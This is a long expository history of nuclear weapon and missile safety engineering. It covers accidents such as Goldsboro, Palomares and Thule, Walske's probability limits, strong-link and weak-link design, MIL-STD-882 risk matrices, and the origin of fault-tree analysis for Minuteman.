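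Both sides could agree that the last switch had worked. Those who found this reassuring argued that the switch was there to stop the bomb from exploding without a crew member's decision, and that it had done so in a violent accident. Jones replied that such switches were far from foolproof, because bombs had flown with the switch set to "arm" after a short circuit or a human error. Stevens describes a case from 1962 in which ground crews unloaded four bombs from an aircraft on alert and found all four in the armed position. After months of work, a Sandia investigator found that a loose nut in one of the aircraft's junction boxes had connected an unused heating circuit to an arming line. This was a common-cause failure, because a single fault had affected all four bombs.

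The public record does not show how close the Goldsboro accident came to causing a nuclear explosion, because nobody knows how likely the aircraft's break-up was to send current through the last switch. Stevens withheld his comments on the accident because the details were classified. He did disclose that Sandia had already designed a modification that would have improved the bomb's response to the accident, but that the Air Force had not yet installed the kits. Afterwards, the Air Force took that type of bomb off alert until it had installed them.

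The accident does tell us something about independence. Suppose that each of four safety mechanisms has a one-in-100 chance of failing in an accident, and that they fail independently. The probability that exactly three of them fail is then

4 × 0.01³ × 0.99

or about four in a million. It is hard to believe that something so unlikely happened within four years of the first sealed weapons entering service. A more plausible explanation is that the mechanisms did not fail independently. Some of them were supposed to detect the conditions of a real attack, and a bomb that falls out of a disintegrating aircraft experiences some of the same conditions as one that a crew has dropped on purpose.

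Two later accidents exposed the explosives in the weapons to impact and fire. In January 1966 a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs collided with its refuelling tanker above Palomares, in southern Spain. The conventional explosives in two bombs went off when they hit the ground and scattered radioactive material. Searchers recovered a third bomb on land and raised the fourth from the sea in April. The Americans removed about 1,400 tons of contaminated soil and vegetation. In January 1968 another B-52 with four bombs crashed on the ice near Thule, in Greenland. Fire and explosion destroyed all four and contaminated the ice with plutonium. The Air Force ended its airborne alert flights the next day.

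In these two accidents the conventional explosives in six bombs detonated, and none produced a nuclear yield. This is good evidence that the design does not usually fail, but very weak support for the claim that the probability of a nuclear yield in such an accident is as low as one in a million, because six successes in six trials are statistically compatible with a failure rate as high as 39 per cent.

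### The Walske letter

The typical requirement limited the probability of a premature detonation during storage, transport and handling to one in a million, but by the late 1960s officials were also unsure whether this applied to each weapon, each year or each accident. Carl Walske, a physicist who advised the Secretary of Defense on atomic energy, noticed that the ambiguous wording could prove embarrassing. If the limit applied to each weapon over its life, the national risk would be about 1 per cent with 10,000 weapons. The United States had about 30,000, which would make it about 3 per cent.

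Sandia's engineers told Walske that they had meant one in a million per accident. In a letter of 14 March 1968, he set separate limits for normal and abnormal conditions, which the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990) reproduces. In normal storage and operation, the probability that component malfunctions cause a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's life. In abnormal conditions, such as a crash or a fire, the limit is one in a million for each exposure or accident. Both limits apply before launch, and Walske allowed a higher probability after it.

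The limit for accidents is a conditional probability that assumes the accident has happened, so designers cannot meet it by arguing that crashes are rare. But the total risk depends on how many crashes the Air Force has. For 30,000 weapons, the limit for normal conditions allows about a three in 100,000 chance of an accidental nuclear explosion over their lives. Thirty accidents, each involving one weapon that just meets the accident limit, would add another three in 100,000. A commander who keeps bombers in the air can therefore increase the danger to the public even if every weapon meets both limits.

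Walske closed another gap in April 1968 with a separate letter on one-point safety. Conventional explosives in a crash usually begin to detonate at a single point. In one case that Stevens describes, the chance of a nuclear yield was about one in 1,000 if the detonation began at a particularly bad point. Someone estimated the chance of its beginning there at one in 1,000 too, and multiplied the two to get one in a million. Stevens thought this exposed a basic weakness of the method, because errors in the separate figures carry through into the product. If each figure is too low by a factor of ten, the result is too low by a factor of 100. Walske required the design to meet the limit of one in a million wherever the detonation began, so designers could no longer use the second estimate to meet it.

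Stevens also argued that when two competing designs both meet the threshold, officials should choose between them on cost, size and weight, and give no credit to the one whose designers call it safer. Nobody can check a claim that one design has a one in five million chance of exploding by accident and another one in ten million, so choosing on such figures would reward optimistic estimates. A fixed threshold also prevents managers from saving money by accepting a design that doesn't meet it.

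The principle works well only if engineers can be confident that a design meets the threshold. When their estimate might be wrong by a factor of ten, extra margin is worthwhile. Designers also have little reason to look for something better if they gain nothing by exceeding the threshold. Stevens himself did not follow the principle strictly. In 1968 he helped to start Project CRESCENT, an attempt to design a bomb with the lowest practicable chance of any explosion, nuclear or conventional, in a crash. The improved bomb would have been several inches wider and correspondingly heavier, which the Air Force was unlikely to accept.

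### Why tests could not prove the figure

An obvious way to check Walske's limit for accidents would be to put weapons through simulated accidents and count the failures. But the shortage of experience that defeated General Electric is just as much of an obstacle here. If each trial fails with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent trials is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

which drops to 5 per cent when *n* is about 3/*p*. To support one in a million with 95 per cent confidence, testers would therefore need about three million trials without a failure, or 100 times as many weapons as the United States owned. A single failure would raise the number of trials to about 4.7 million. The limit of one in a billion for normal conditions would require about three billion complete weapon lifetimes.

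Even this assumes that the trials resemble future accidents. Engineers can burn a weapon or drop it from a tower as often as they can afford to, but these tests are weak evidence of how it would behave in a crash that crushes it, soaks it in fuel and then sets it alight. According to Weaver, the safety department that Sandia formed in 1968 concluded that existing methods could not measure the probability. There had been too few accidents for statistics, the range of possible accidents was too wide, and nobody knew how the safety components would behave across that range.

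The department began to heat, crush and short-circuit components to see what would happen. Some results shocked its engineers. Circuit boards melted and made new connections, wires from opposite sides of a weapon touched, and switches closed under impact. The staff kept the damaged hardware in what they called the burned board room, where they displayed it to Sandia's managers and visiting defence officials. The damage showed that safety calculations had rested on false assumptions about how materials behave, though it could not establish the probability of an accidental explosion.

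### Barriers that fail predictably

Within about two years the department had proposed a different approach, later called enhanced nuclear detonation safety. Weaver explains it through three principles. Isolation means that a barrier keeps electricity and other energy away from the parts that would start a detonation. Incompatibility means that the barrier opens only to a signal so unusual that no accident is likely to produce it. Inoperability means that an essential part of the weapon must fail before the barrier does, because any barrier will give way in a hot enough fire.

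Engineers call the gate in the barrier a strong link and the part that is meant to fail early a weak link. The weak link works like an electrical fuse, which melts before the wiring behind it overheats. Engineers need to show only that the weak link fails before the strong link does, which they can test directly without predicting how hot a fire will get or how long it will burn. A part that is certain to fail in a fire makes the weapon safer, although it would be a defect if the aim were reliability.

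No single device could meet a limit of one in a million, so designers combined several. Two independent subsystems that each fail in one accident in 1,000 would meet it, and three would reduce the chance to one in a billion. Testing the subsystems separately also takes far fewer trials. About 3,000 trials without a failure support a failure rate of one in 1,000, so two subsystems need about 6,000 in total, while testing the whole weapon against the one-in-a-million limit would need about three million.

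This saving depends entirely on the assumption that the barriers fail independently. If the blow or fire that defeats barrier A also defeats barrier B in just 1 per cent of cases, the risk of detonation is ten times Walske's limit, even though each barrier has passed its own tests. Testing independence directly would bring back the original difficulty, because an engineer would need about 3,000 accidents that had already defeated A to show that B then fails at most once in 1,000 times.

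Engineers therefore have to use physics to argue that the barriers are independent, for instance by designing them to rely on different materials or respond to different kinds of energy. Weaver admits that true independence becomes harder to achieve as a weapon grows more complex. The figure of one in a million is thus based on component tests, computer models, and an argument that no single event will defeat all the barriers at once, rather than on an observed failure rate.

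### The Drell panel

In 1990 the House Armed Services Committee asked an outside panel led by the physicist Sidney Drell to examine the safety of the stockpile. The panel confirmed that no American weapon accident had ever produced a nuclear yield, and that none had scattered plutonium since airborne alert ended in 1968. It also praised the professionalism of the military services. But many older weapons did not meet the modern criteria, and officials had left serious problems unattended for at least ten years after learning of them.

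Safety changes came slowly. Sandia developed the enhanced safety system in 1972, and the first bomb to use it entered the stockpile in 1977. According to Weaver, only half the stockpile had the system by 1990. The services had been waiting for new weapons to replace old ones, and building them had taken priority in the improvement budget. A government task group had earlier found it distressing that officials knew of technical means to improve stockpile safety in 1973 but did not begin modifying weapons until 1984.

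Drell's panel argued that those who say a system is safe should have to prove it, and that a lack of evidence of danger should not be enough. The panel also warned that a successful record might owe something to luck and could make people complacent. Statistics supported this advice, because a probability near one in a million can hardly be told apart from one 1,000 times higher using only a few decades of experience.

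The panel accepted Walske's limits but called them very demanding. Meeting them would take good data, careful fault trees and "a certain amount of good judgment". Because judgment can be wrong, the panel wanted independent "Red Teams" to challenge each weapon's design and handling. No team member could belong to the group developing that weapon, and the team could take an unresolved dispute as far as the Secretaries of Defense and Energy. The existing review groups had a conflict of interest because an officer from the service that used the weapon always chaired them and most members reported to that service.

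The panel disagreed with Stevens on one point. It asked the laboratories to compete to design warheads that were "as safe as physically possible", and only then to consider whether the penalties in weight and yield were acceptable to the military. This approach gives designers a reason to go past the threshold. The Pentagon's more cautious policy was to seek maximum safety "consistent with operational requirements", and the panel thought that these requirements had usually come first during the Cold War.

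### The organisational argument

Another objection concerns the people and institutions around the weapon, and better hardware does not resolve it. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however hard their operators try. He meant systems that are both complex, so that small failures combine in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so that trouble spreads before anyone can stop it. Extra safety devices may not help, because they add complexity. Researchers at Berkeley were more hopeful after studying aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They found that organisations could run dangerous systems with very few accidents if their leaders put safety first, provided backups, trained constantly and learned from mistakes.

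Scott Sagan, a political scientist, compared the two theories with the history of American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He had expected the hopeful theory to do well, since these forces had money, discipline and an apparently excellent record. Instead, he found a long series of dangerous incidents, and his conclusions were closer to Perrow's. One of his examples was Thule, where the B-52 had been circling to watch an early-warning radar station in case the station's communications failed. If it had crashed on the base and one of its bombs had exploded, commanders in the United States would have lost contact with the station and might have concluded that a Soviet attack had begun, a mistake the flight was meant to help prevent.

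Sagan also argued that organisations learn less from near misses than they could, because their members have careers and budgets to protect. Stevens, who was proud of Sandia's work, gives evidence of this. When the Strategic Air Command first put loaded bombers on ground alert, nobody told the Atomic Energy Commission that some carried older bombs with the core already in the insertion mechanism. In a 1960s memorandum entitled "Let's Get Serious About Nuclear Safety", the Sandia engineer Tom Brumleve pointed out that far more staff were assessing whether weapons would work than whether they were safe. Sandia recalled the memorandum and kept a single copy on file.

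There is also evidence for the other theory. Brumleve's complaints led to a management review in early 1968, to which he was invited, and within months Sandia had created the department that developed the new safety principles. In 1967 a Sandia engineer on a review group objected to how the Livermore laboratory planned to prepare a nuclear device for an underground test. The test was postponed until Livermore changed the procedure. Livermore's test director then tried and failed to have the engineer removed from such groups. Stevens listed management commitment, independence and technical competence as the conditions for a good safety review, and thought competence mattered most.

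The absence of accidental nuclear explosions is not strong evidence for either theory. Suppose that 30 accidents exposed sealed weapons to the danger of a nuclear detonation. If the probability of detonation in each accident was one in a million, the chance of no detonation in all 30 is more than 99.99 per cent. If it was one in 100, or 10,000 times higher, the chance is still 74 per cent. The record is, however, strong evidence against a probability as high as one in ten, which would leave only a 4 per cent chance of no detonation.

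Near misses reveal more about safety than the absence of accidental explosions does, because they show which barriers failed and whether they failed together. But they are useful only if someone reports and investigates them. In 1962, four bombs were found armed, but the Defense Department did not classify the discovery as an accident, so it had no duty to send a response team. The loose nut was found only because one engineer kept looking.

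## Missiles that exploded in their silos, and the first system safety standard

Sandia's engineers were responsible for the warhead, but other companies built the missile, which could kill the people working on it whether or not it carried a warhead. An Atlas F, one of the early American intercontinental missiles, stood upright in an underground silo with kerosene already in its tanks. To launch it, the crew pumped in liquid oxygen and raised the missile to the surface on a lift. Nancy Leveson, in *An Introduction to System Safety*, reports that four of the 71 Atlas F missiles blew up in their silos within 18 months of the fleet becoming operational. The explosions happened between June 1963 and May 1964, while crews were practising loading propellants.

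In December 1960 a Titan I missile also exploded, at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, when the lift failed while lowering the fuelled missile into its silo. The later Titan II used propellants that could stay in its tanks, so crews no longer had to load liquid oxygen before a launch. But in August 1965 a fire in a Titan II silo near Searcy, Arkansas, killed 53 workers who were modifying the site. It was the programme's deadliest accident, although the missile survived. In 1980, near Damascus, Arkansas, a technician dropped a socket that pierced a Titan II's fuel tank. The missile exploded hours later, killing an airman and throwing its warhead out of the silo.

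Leveson, an engineer at MIT who has long advised NASA, writes that the Air Force had usually blamed accidents on pilot error. A missile has no pilot, so investigators had to look for other causes of the early losses. They traced a large share of those losses to deficiencies in design, operation and management.

### Why nobody had noticed the faults

Fly-fix-fly requires many flights. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, a new aircraft often made hundreds of development flights before it entered service, and the Air Force often flew each production aircraft several times before accepting it. Nobody could test-fly a missile this way before accepting it, because each missile could fly only once.

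Some aircraft engineers disliked fly-fix-fly long before the missile programmes. In January 1946 Amos Wood presented a paper to the Institute of the Aeronautical Sciences in New York on how a manufacturer should organise its safety work, with analysis before accidents as well as after them. That September William Stieglitz told the same institute that safety "must be designed and built into airplanes", as stability and strength were. He wanted manufacturers to have a safety group as important as the group that calculated stresses. The Air Force Safety Agency's *Air Force System Safety Handbook* (2000) treats these two papers as the beginning of system safety, which the missile programmes later made compulsory.

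The rush to develop every subsystem at once also made faults more likely. If a turbopump vibrated more than its specification allowed, engineers might have to change the engine, the structure and even the warhead, while other teams were already building to the old design. Leveson adds that each designer was responsible for the reliability of one component or subsystem, and no one was specifically responsible for safety. Many faults therefore went unnoticed where one team's work met another's.

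Such a fault can occur even when every part works as specified. Suppose one company builds a valve that closes within a tenth of a second, as its contract requires, and another builds a pipe that withstands the specified pressure. Both pass their tests. But when the valve shuts on fast-moving liquid oxygen, the pressure surges beyond what the pipe can bear. Calculating each part's reliability would not reveal the danger. Better communication between companies might reveal it, but the Air Force's Missile Safety Division complained that it was extremely difficult to keep them exchanging information about design faults because so many were involved and the technology was changing so fast.

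The approach had good results by other measures. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the first Atlas squadron was operational in little more than five years, when the government's expert committee had expected six to eight. The programme recovered even after five Atlases in a row failed about six months before the missile was due to enter service. The magazine also credits PERT, a method for tracking how each task in a project depends on others, with letting managers foresee the full consequences of a design change. But PERT dealt with schedules and costs. Managers could use it to see that a redesigned pump would delay the engine, but they needed a different analysis to learn whether the pump could start a fire.

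### The 1962 exhibit and its successors

The first safety specification to cover a whole missile system was BSD Exhibit 62-41, from the Air Force's Ballistic Systems Division. The Air Force Safety Agency's handbook dates the exhibit to April 1960 in one passage and to April 1962, with a second edition that October, in another. The 1962 date is almost certainly right, since the exhibit's number begins with 62 and the division did not take that name until 1961.

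The exhibit came out more than a year before the first of the four Atlas F silo explosions, so the explosions can only have strengthened the case for what followed it. Earlier failures may have prompted the exhibit, which would fit Leveson's account of system safety as a response to the early missile losses.

The exhibit applied to ballistic missiles from initial design until crews had installed and checked them. A contractor had to write a system safety plan and submit its technical and management procedures to the Air Force for approval. It had to analyse the system for hazards and sort them into four classes of severity, from safe to catastrophic. Its engineers had to try to minimise each hazard first through the design, then with safety devices, then with warning devices, and only as a last resort with special procedures. Safety had to be consistent with the missile's other requirements,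 which could take priority over it.

In the autumn of 1962 the director of the Minuteman programme made system safety a contract deliverable, so the contractor had to deliver safety work to the Air Force as well as hardware. The change was still under way that year. Boeing's *WS-133A Tactical Base Safety Standards*, revised in June 1962 for crews preparing the Minuteman bases, barred smoking within 100 feet of a missile and unloading missiles when an electrical storm was within five miles. It also covered safety glasses, seat belts and the testing of drinking water. Most of these rules were procedures, which the exhibit ranked as the last resort. The document's "Program Plan" section contained only the words "To be added".

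The Air Force extended the requirement to aircraft, spacecraft and electronic systems in September 1963 with specification MIL-S-38130. Contractors now had to do separate analyses of how the subsystems worked together, how they could fail and how people would operate them. They had to eliminate catastrophic hazards and minimise critical ones, the next most severe class. By 1964, Rex Gordon was describing "System Safety Engineering" in *Engineering Safety Into Missile-Space Systems* as a new methodology that contracts covered alongside design and development. A revision in June 1966 called for "maximum safety consistent with operational requirements" and added an early hazard study that required no mathematics.

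In July 1969 the Department of Defense replaced the specification with MIL-STD-882, *Standard Practice for System Safety*, which applied to all the armed services. It covered ships, vehicles and munitions as well as missiles and aircraft, from the first concept to operational use. A contractor had to produce a safety programme plan and carry out specified tasks in each phase. Because the standard now applied to small projects too, the buyer could drop requirements that did not suit them.

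The next major revision, MIL-STD-882A of June 1977, added levels of probability to the classification of hazards, which contractors had until then classified by severity alone. Taken literally, the 1963 rule that catastrophic hazards must be eliminated could not be met for a missile full of explosive propellant. Under the 1977 revision, the military could keep such a hazard if its engineers had made an accident unlikely enough and an official with authority accepted the remaining risk.

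It is difficult to show how many accidents all this prevented. The Air Force Safety Agency compares two Navy fighters with somewhat similar missions. The F-4, which had no formal system safety programme, had 9.52 accidents from material failure per 100,000 flying hours up to 1981, compared with 5.77 for the F-14, whose airframe did have one. The agency warns that the comparison proves little, because the F-14 was also a newer design from a different company. The Navy still spent at least $110 million on 66 safety changes to the F-14 between 1973 and 1982.

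Individual cases are more persuasive. A safety engineer working on the PAVE LOW helicopter found that if one radar circuit lost voltage, the aircraft would receive a command to fly at zero altitude, with no warning to the pilot. He knew that two other aircraft used the same system and contacted their programmes. The services quickly barred all three from certain low-level missions until engineers corrected the fault.

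### Rating a hazard

The current version is the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E*, issued in May 2012 and amended in September 2023. A working group has been preparing to revise it. DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported in *MIL-STD-882E* that the group had found 62 gaps in the standard, and that the Air Force would write version F if the department's standardisation council approved. The department had not published version F by the start of September 2026.

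The procedure is easiest to follow with a real hazard, such as the one that destroyed the four Atlas F missiles, although nobody rated that hazard this way at the time.

The analyst first identifies the hazard and the accident, or "mishap", it could cause. Here the hazard is liquid oxygen flowing into a missile that already holds kerosene, inside a closed silo. If oxygen leaks and meets fuel, a spark can cause an explosion. The analyst records the hazard and the mishap in a log the programme keeps for as long as the system exists.

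The analyst next rates the severity of the worst credible outcome. A mishap is catastrophic if it could kill someone or cause losses of at least $10 million, and critical if it could cause permanent partial disability or losses of at least $1 million. The two lower categories, marginal and negligible, cover lesser injuries and losses. An explosion in a silo is catastrophic because it could kill the people working there.

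The analyst then rates the probability. An appendix to the standard suggests numerical limits for the levels, which apply to one item over its life. Four losses among 71 missiles come to 5.6 per cent, which makes the mishap "probable". The two ratings together give a place in the matrix:

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (1 in 10 or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
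| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (1 in a million to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (less than 1 in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The Atlas hazard is therefore a high risk, so engineers have to look for ways to reduce it. The order of preference has changed little since 1962. The best solution is a design without the hazard, such as Minuteman, which burned solid propellant and needed no liquid oxygen. If that is impossible, engineers can alter the design to make leaks rarer. The next choice is an automatic device, such as a valve that stops the flow when a sensor detects oxygen in the silo. An alarm ranks lower because someone has to hear it and respond correctly. Signs, procedures, training and protective equipment come last.

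The matrix has one more level, "eliminated", for a hazard that can no longer cause a mishap. According to slides on the standard from the National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA), no amount of training, warnings or protective equipment can bring a hazard to this level. Otherwise a contractor could leave a dangerous valve in place, write a stricter checklist and declare the hazard eliminated.

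If better valves and an automatic shut-off cut the probability of an explosion to one in 2,000 over a missile's life, the mishap would then be "remote" and the risk "serious". For the whole fleet of 71, the chance of at least one explosion would still be about 3.5 per cent. The one in 2,000 figure would also be largely a matter of judgment, because even a record of no losses among all 71 missiles could not have ruled out a probability of 4 per cent for each missile.

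### Accepting what remains

Someone must then accept the remaining risk before the programme exposes people to it. Under Pentagon policy, the programme manager can accept a low or medium risk. A serious risk goes to the programme executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes, and a high risk goes to the official in charge of all the service's purchasing. For serious and high risks, a representative of the people who will use the system must also agree. NDIA's *MIL-STD-882E* (2012) explains how these rules apply to tests, new equipment and programmes shared by several services.

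Walske's letter set a number that every nuclear weapon had to meet, whereas MIL-STD-882E allows any risk in the matrix, even a high one, if a sufficiently senior official signs for it. The standard can therefore apply to a truck as well as a missile, and an investigator can later find out who accepted the risk. But the official who signs usually belongs to the organisation that wants the weapon, and people who live near the base have no representative in the process.

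The signature also covers only identified hazards. The Air Force Safety Agency points out that the risk passed on to the crew includes the risk from unidentified hazards, which it describes by saying, "It's real. It's important. But it's not measurable." The Atlas crews would have been exposed to any interface fault the analysts had missed, whatever risk an official had accepted on their behalf.

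The department considers the matrix and the signature essential. *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) describes the working group's search for a civilian standard that could replace MIL-STD-882E, as federal policy encourages. The group identified 31 candidates and judged only one worth a full evaluation. It rejected that one in December 2022, partly because the standard had no mandatory matrix and did not require anyone to approve a risk before people were exposed to it.

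### Whose safety

Boeing's 1962 base standards defined safety as the "optimum degree of freedom" from undesired events that endanger life, health or property. Later military definitions added damage to the environment. These definitions cover the crew, the maintenance workers and the equipment. According to the Air Force Safety Agency, the 1969 standard was the first to list protecting the public as a formal objective.

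Destroying a target does not count as a mishap, because a mishap is defined as an *unplanned* event. The definitions do not otherwise make an exception for harm to the enemy. The agency defines safety as freedom from conditions that can cause death, injury or damage, and a nuclear missile heading for a city does not meet that definition.

Safety also served the mission. The agency gives the ultimate objective of system safety as "MAXIMIZED COMBAT CAPABILITY", and notes that the roughly 50 aircraft the Air Force lost in 1989 would have equipped an entire fighter wing. An accident that destroys a bomber has the same effect on the force as an enemy shooting it down. Safety engineers had to keep the weapon available and prevent it from harming its own side or the public before it was used, while politicians and generals decided whether it should be used.

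In September 2023 the department moved this boundary slightly by amending the standard. As Hales explains, the standard now lists civilian harm among the matters that engineers must consider when they identify a system's requirements. The amendment followed a plan, adopted in 2022, to reduce the harm that American operations do to civilians. The plan called for safety reviews of future weapons to consider features such as a way to abort an attack after launch or to reduce the size of the explosion. Under the older definitions, a civilian's death might not have counted as a safety matter if the missile hit where its crew aimed it, because nothing had malfunctioned.

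The change is modest. Hales lists a definition, some wording in the foreword and one more item in a list of example requirements, but no new way of rating civilian harm in the matrix. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)*, quote the definition, which excludes damage to objects that are military objectives under the law of war, so harm to the intended target remains outside the scope of safety.

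### Arguments over the matrix

The matrix sorts a wide range of risks into a few boxes. "Remote" covers probabilities from one in 1,000 to one in a million, so two catastrophic hazards can get the same rating even though one is nearly 1,000 times as likely as the other. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox argued in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that a typical matrix can also rank a smaller risk above a larger one.

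MIL-STD-882E can rate a hazard with a smaller expected loss as the higher risk. For example, suppose one hazard would cause a $10 million loss with a probability of two in a million, and another would cause a $900,000 loss with a probability of nine in 1,000. Their expected losses are $20 and $8,100. The standard rates the first as serious, because it is catastrophic and remote, and the second as only medium, because it is marginal and occasional. A programme that spent its money in the order of the ratings would therefore deal with the first hazard before the second.

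Treating probabilities of one in 1,001 and one in 999,999 alike would be unjustified even if expected loss were the wrong measure. A defender could argue that it is, because a military service can absorb many small losses more easily than one disaster, and that would justify giving extra weight to severity.

The boundaries between the boxes also create a temptation to underrate risks. If an analyst rates a catastrophic mishap as remote instead of occasional, the risk drops from high to serious and a less senior official makes the decision. Where there are no data, the analyst must choose between descriptions such as "unlikely, but possible" and "likely to occur sometime", and a manager who is behind schedule may prefer the first. NDIA's slides recommend using representative data on how often a mishap occurs, when available, rather than verbal judgments.

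*Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) notes that the military standard does little to define the measures each level of risk calls for. Two contractors could therefore rate a hazard identically and then do very different amounts of work on it. The paper proposes borrowing from ISO 26262, a safety standard for cars.

Leveson makes the best case for rough ratings, although she defends judgment in general rather than the matrix itself. She estimates that engineers make 70 to 90 per cent of safety-related design decisions early in a project, when they usually have no failure data. At that stage they can only judge likelihood roughly, but that is usually enough to decide which hazards to tackle first. By the time they can calculate a precise probability, the design may be too expensive to change.

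She also thinks calculated probabilities can be misleading, because they tend to omit design errors, poor management and parts that work correctly but interact badly. Her example is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. The sensors in its landing legs and the software that shut down its engines both worked as specified, but together they could switch the engines off too early. If the engineers had understood this sequence well enough to calculate its probability, they could have corrected the software.

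This is a good reason to use rough ratings when deciding what to fix, but a weaker one when deciding what to leave alone. If an engineer wrongly ranks one hazard above another, at worst they are fixed in the wrong order. But an official who accepts a catastrophic hazard because it is rated "improbable" is relying on its probability being below one in a million, and a rough judgment cannot distinguish that from one in 10,000.

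## Minuteman and the invention of the fault tree

Minuteman's solid propellant avoided the hazard that had destroyed the Atlas missiles, but Minuteman carried a risk of accidental launch. Each missile stood ready to fire at all times, and its crew could launch it with coded electrical signals from an underground control centre some miles away. If equipment faults imitated those signals, a nuclear missile might take off without an order. In the early 1960s the Air Force had Bell Telephone Laboratories, AT&T's research arm, study how well the launch control system guarded against this. Bell's engineers had to estimate the probability of such a launch and identify the parts whose failure would raise it most.

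Failure modes and effects analysis did not suit the problem because it examines failures one at a time, and an accidental launch would usually require several together. Checking every combination from the bottom up was impractical. A system with 1,000 parts has about 500,000 pairs of parts and 166 million groups of three, nearly all of them irrelevant to a launch. Bell's engineers therefore started from the launch and asked what could cause it, then what could cause each of those causes, until they reached individual components. They called the diagram a fault tree.

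Later accounts credit the fault tree to H. A. Watson of Bell. Ericson (2000), in *Fault Tree Analysis*, names A. Mearns as Watson's collaborator and dates the work to about 1961, while IEEE's *Fault Tree Analysis* gives 1962. The best evidence is Bell's *Launch Control Safety Study*, dated 15 September 1962 and issued in at least two volumes. Two of its sections appear in Boeing's *WS-133B Fault Tree Analysis Program Plan*. They do not name Watson, but they describe finished trees for most of the launch control system, so the engineers must have started well before September. Watson may have had the idea in 1961, but 1962 is the earliest year that a document supports.

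### How a fault tree works

Bell explained the idea with a household hot-water tank. A temperature sensor signals a controller, which closes a gas valve when the water is hot enough. If the sensor, the controller or the gas valve fails, the burner may stay on. A relief valve should then let out the excess pressure, so the tank bursts only if the relief valve has failed as well.

To draw the tree, an analyst writes "tank bursts" at the top of the page. Under it goes an AND gate, because a burst requires both a failed relief valve and continuous heating. Under "continuous heating" goes an OR gate, because any one of three failures is enough. In Boolean algebra, where a dot means "and" and a plus sign means "or", the tree becomes

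*F* = *A* · (*B* + *C* + *D*)

where *F* is the burst, *A* is the failure of the relief valve, and *B*, *C* and *D* are the failures of the sensor, the controller and the gas valve.

The order of the failures also matters. If the burner sticks on while the relief valve still works, water floods the basement and the householder has time to turn off the gas. If the relief valve fails first, nobody notices, and the tank may work normally for years until the burner sticks. Bell's engineers concluded that a burst was more likely to happen the second way, and they included the time a fault could remain hidden when they calculated the risk of a launch.

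The Minuteman tree used the same logic in far more detail. An electrical signal could reach one of the first-stage ignitors only if a firing circuit discharged and the path to the ignitor was complete. The path would be complete if a switch contact was in the launch position or if a test load had shorted. The contact would be in that position if it had shorted or if something had driven the whole switch to "launch". Bell's analysts followed each branch down until they reached a circuit or component whose failure rate they could estimate.

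### What counted as an accidental launch

Boeing assembled the Minuteman system and had to extend Bell's analysis to the next version. Boeing's plan for this work dates from 1963. It added many of the mathematical pages in a later revision, and a few are on forms dated March 1964. The contract required Boeing to find the probabilities of two events. A "faulty launch" is one that the crew has ordered but that sends an armed warhead outside the permitted area. An "inadvertent launch" is an unwanted ignition of the first stage, caused by one or more faults, while the silo cover is open. It counts wherever the missile lands and whether or not the later stages fire.

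The choice of top event determines what the analysis can find. Bell had included ignition of the missile under a closed cover, which it called an "in-silo explosion". Boeing's definition left this case out, although such an explosion could destroy the missile and kill anyone working on it. Boeing also excluded "human intervention" from its definition of a fault, so the tree did not cover a launch by a disobedient crew. Its definition of a hazard, however, was unusually broad and covered danger to "the international relations of the United States" as well as to life, health and property.

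Boeing divided its sample tree for inadvertent launch into three main branches under an OR gate:

- The final launch sequence starts from the beginning when it should not, for example because the equipment has accepted a false command. Nothing can reverse the sequence once it has begun, so Boeing counted every such start as a launch.
- The sequence starts partway through, and random failures have already done the work of the steps it skipped.
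- No sequence runs at all, and random failures open the silo and ignite the engine by themselves.

Boeing acknowledged that analysts could divide the tree differently, but this division let them examine parts of the system separately before considering how they interacted. Bell had divided its tree by equipment. One branch covered the unit that sent the firing signals, another the equipment that decoded commands, and the third the "launch enable system", which controlled a safety switch at each missile.

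The Air Force had added the launch enable system partly to make an accidental launch less likely. But if the switch stayed on "safe" when the system failed, an enemy could have stopped the missiles from firing by damaging the system. The designers therefore gave up some safety and made the switch arm itself when the system failed, so that the missiles could still fire in a war. As a result, many single faults could arm the switch, and Bell's tree for the system consists mostly of OR gates. Sandia's engineers later took the opposite approach with the warhead, which they designed to become unusable in an accident.

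Boeing called the final result of each tree the "safety constant", meaning the probability that the unwanted event happens within a stated period. For an inadvertent launch, that period is the life of the system. The name is misleading because a larger safety constant means a less safe system, and the figure changes with the length of the period. Boeing's plan includes a table for the targets, but it lists each only as ten to an unspecified power and leaves the values to other volumes.

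The work also gave contractors a reason to exchange information about faults, which the Air Force had struggled to arrange. Seven companies drew fault trees for their own equipment. Boeing then combined the trees, checked that they were compatible and dealt with problems where one company's equipment met another's. The companies met every month, and each had to send people who knew the work well enough to promise a date for supplying any missing data.

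### Putting numbers on the gates

Boeing's formulas use two quantities for each fault. The failure rate λ is how often the fault occurs per hour, and the duration τ is how many hours it lasts before someone repairs it or shuts the equipment down. At an OR gate any of the faults is enough, so the rates add:

λ = λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ

At an AND gate the faults must exist at the same time. Suppose there are two. At any moment, the chance that fault 1 is present is about λ₁τ₁. New cases of fault 2 occur at the rate λ₂, so fault 2 joins an existing fault 1 at the rate λ₁λ₂τ₁. In the same way, fault 1 joins an existing fault 2 at the rate λ₁λ₂τ₂. Adding the two gives

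λ = λ₁λ₂(τ₁ + τ₂)

The formula holds as long as each λτ is small. If the pair feeds into a higher gate, the analyst also needs the average time the two faults overlap, which is τ₁τ₂/(τ₁ + τ₂).

In an invented example, a missile launches if two faults coexist. Each occurs at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, or about once in 11 years, and lasts 48 hours. The launch rate is then

10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ × (48 + 48) = 9.6 × 10⁻⁹ per hour

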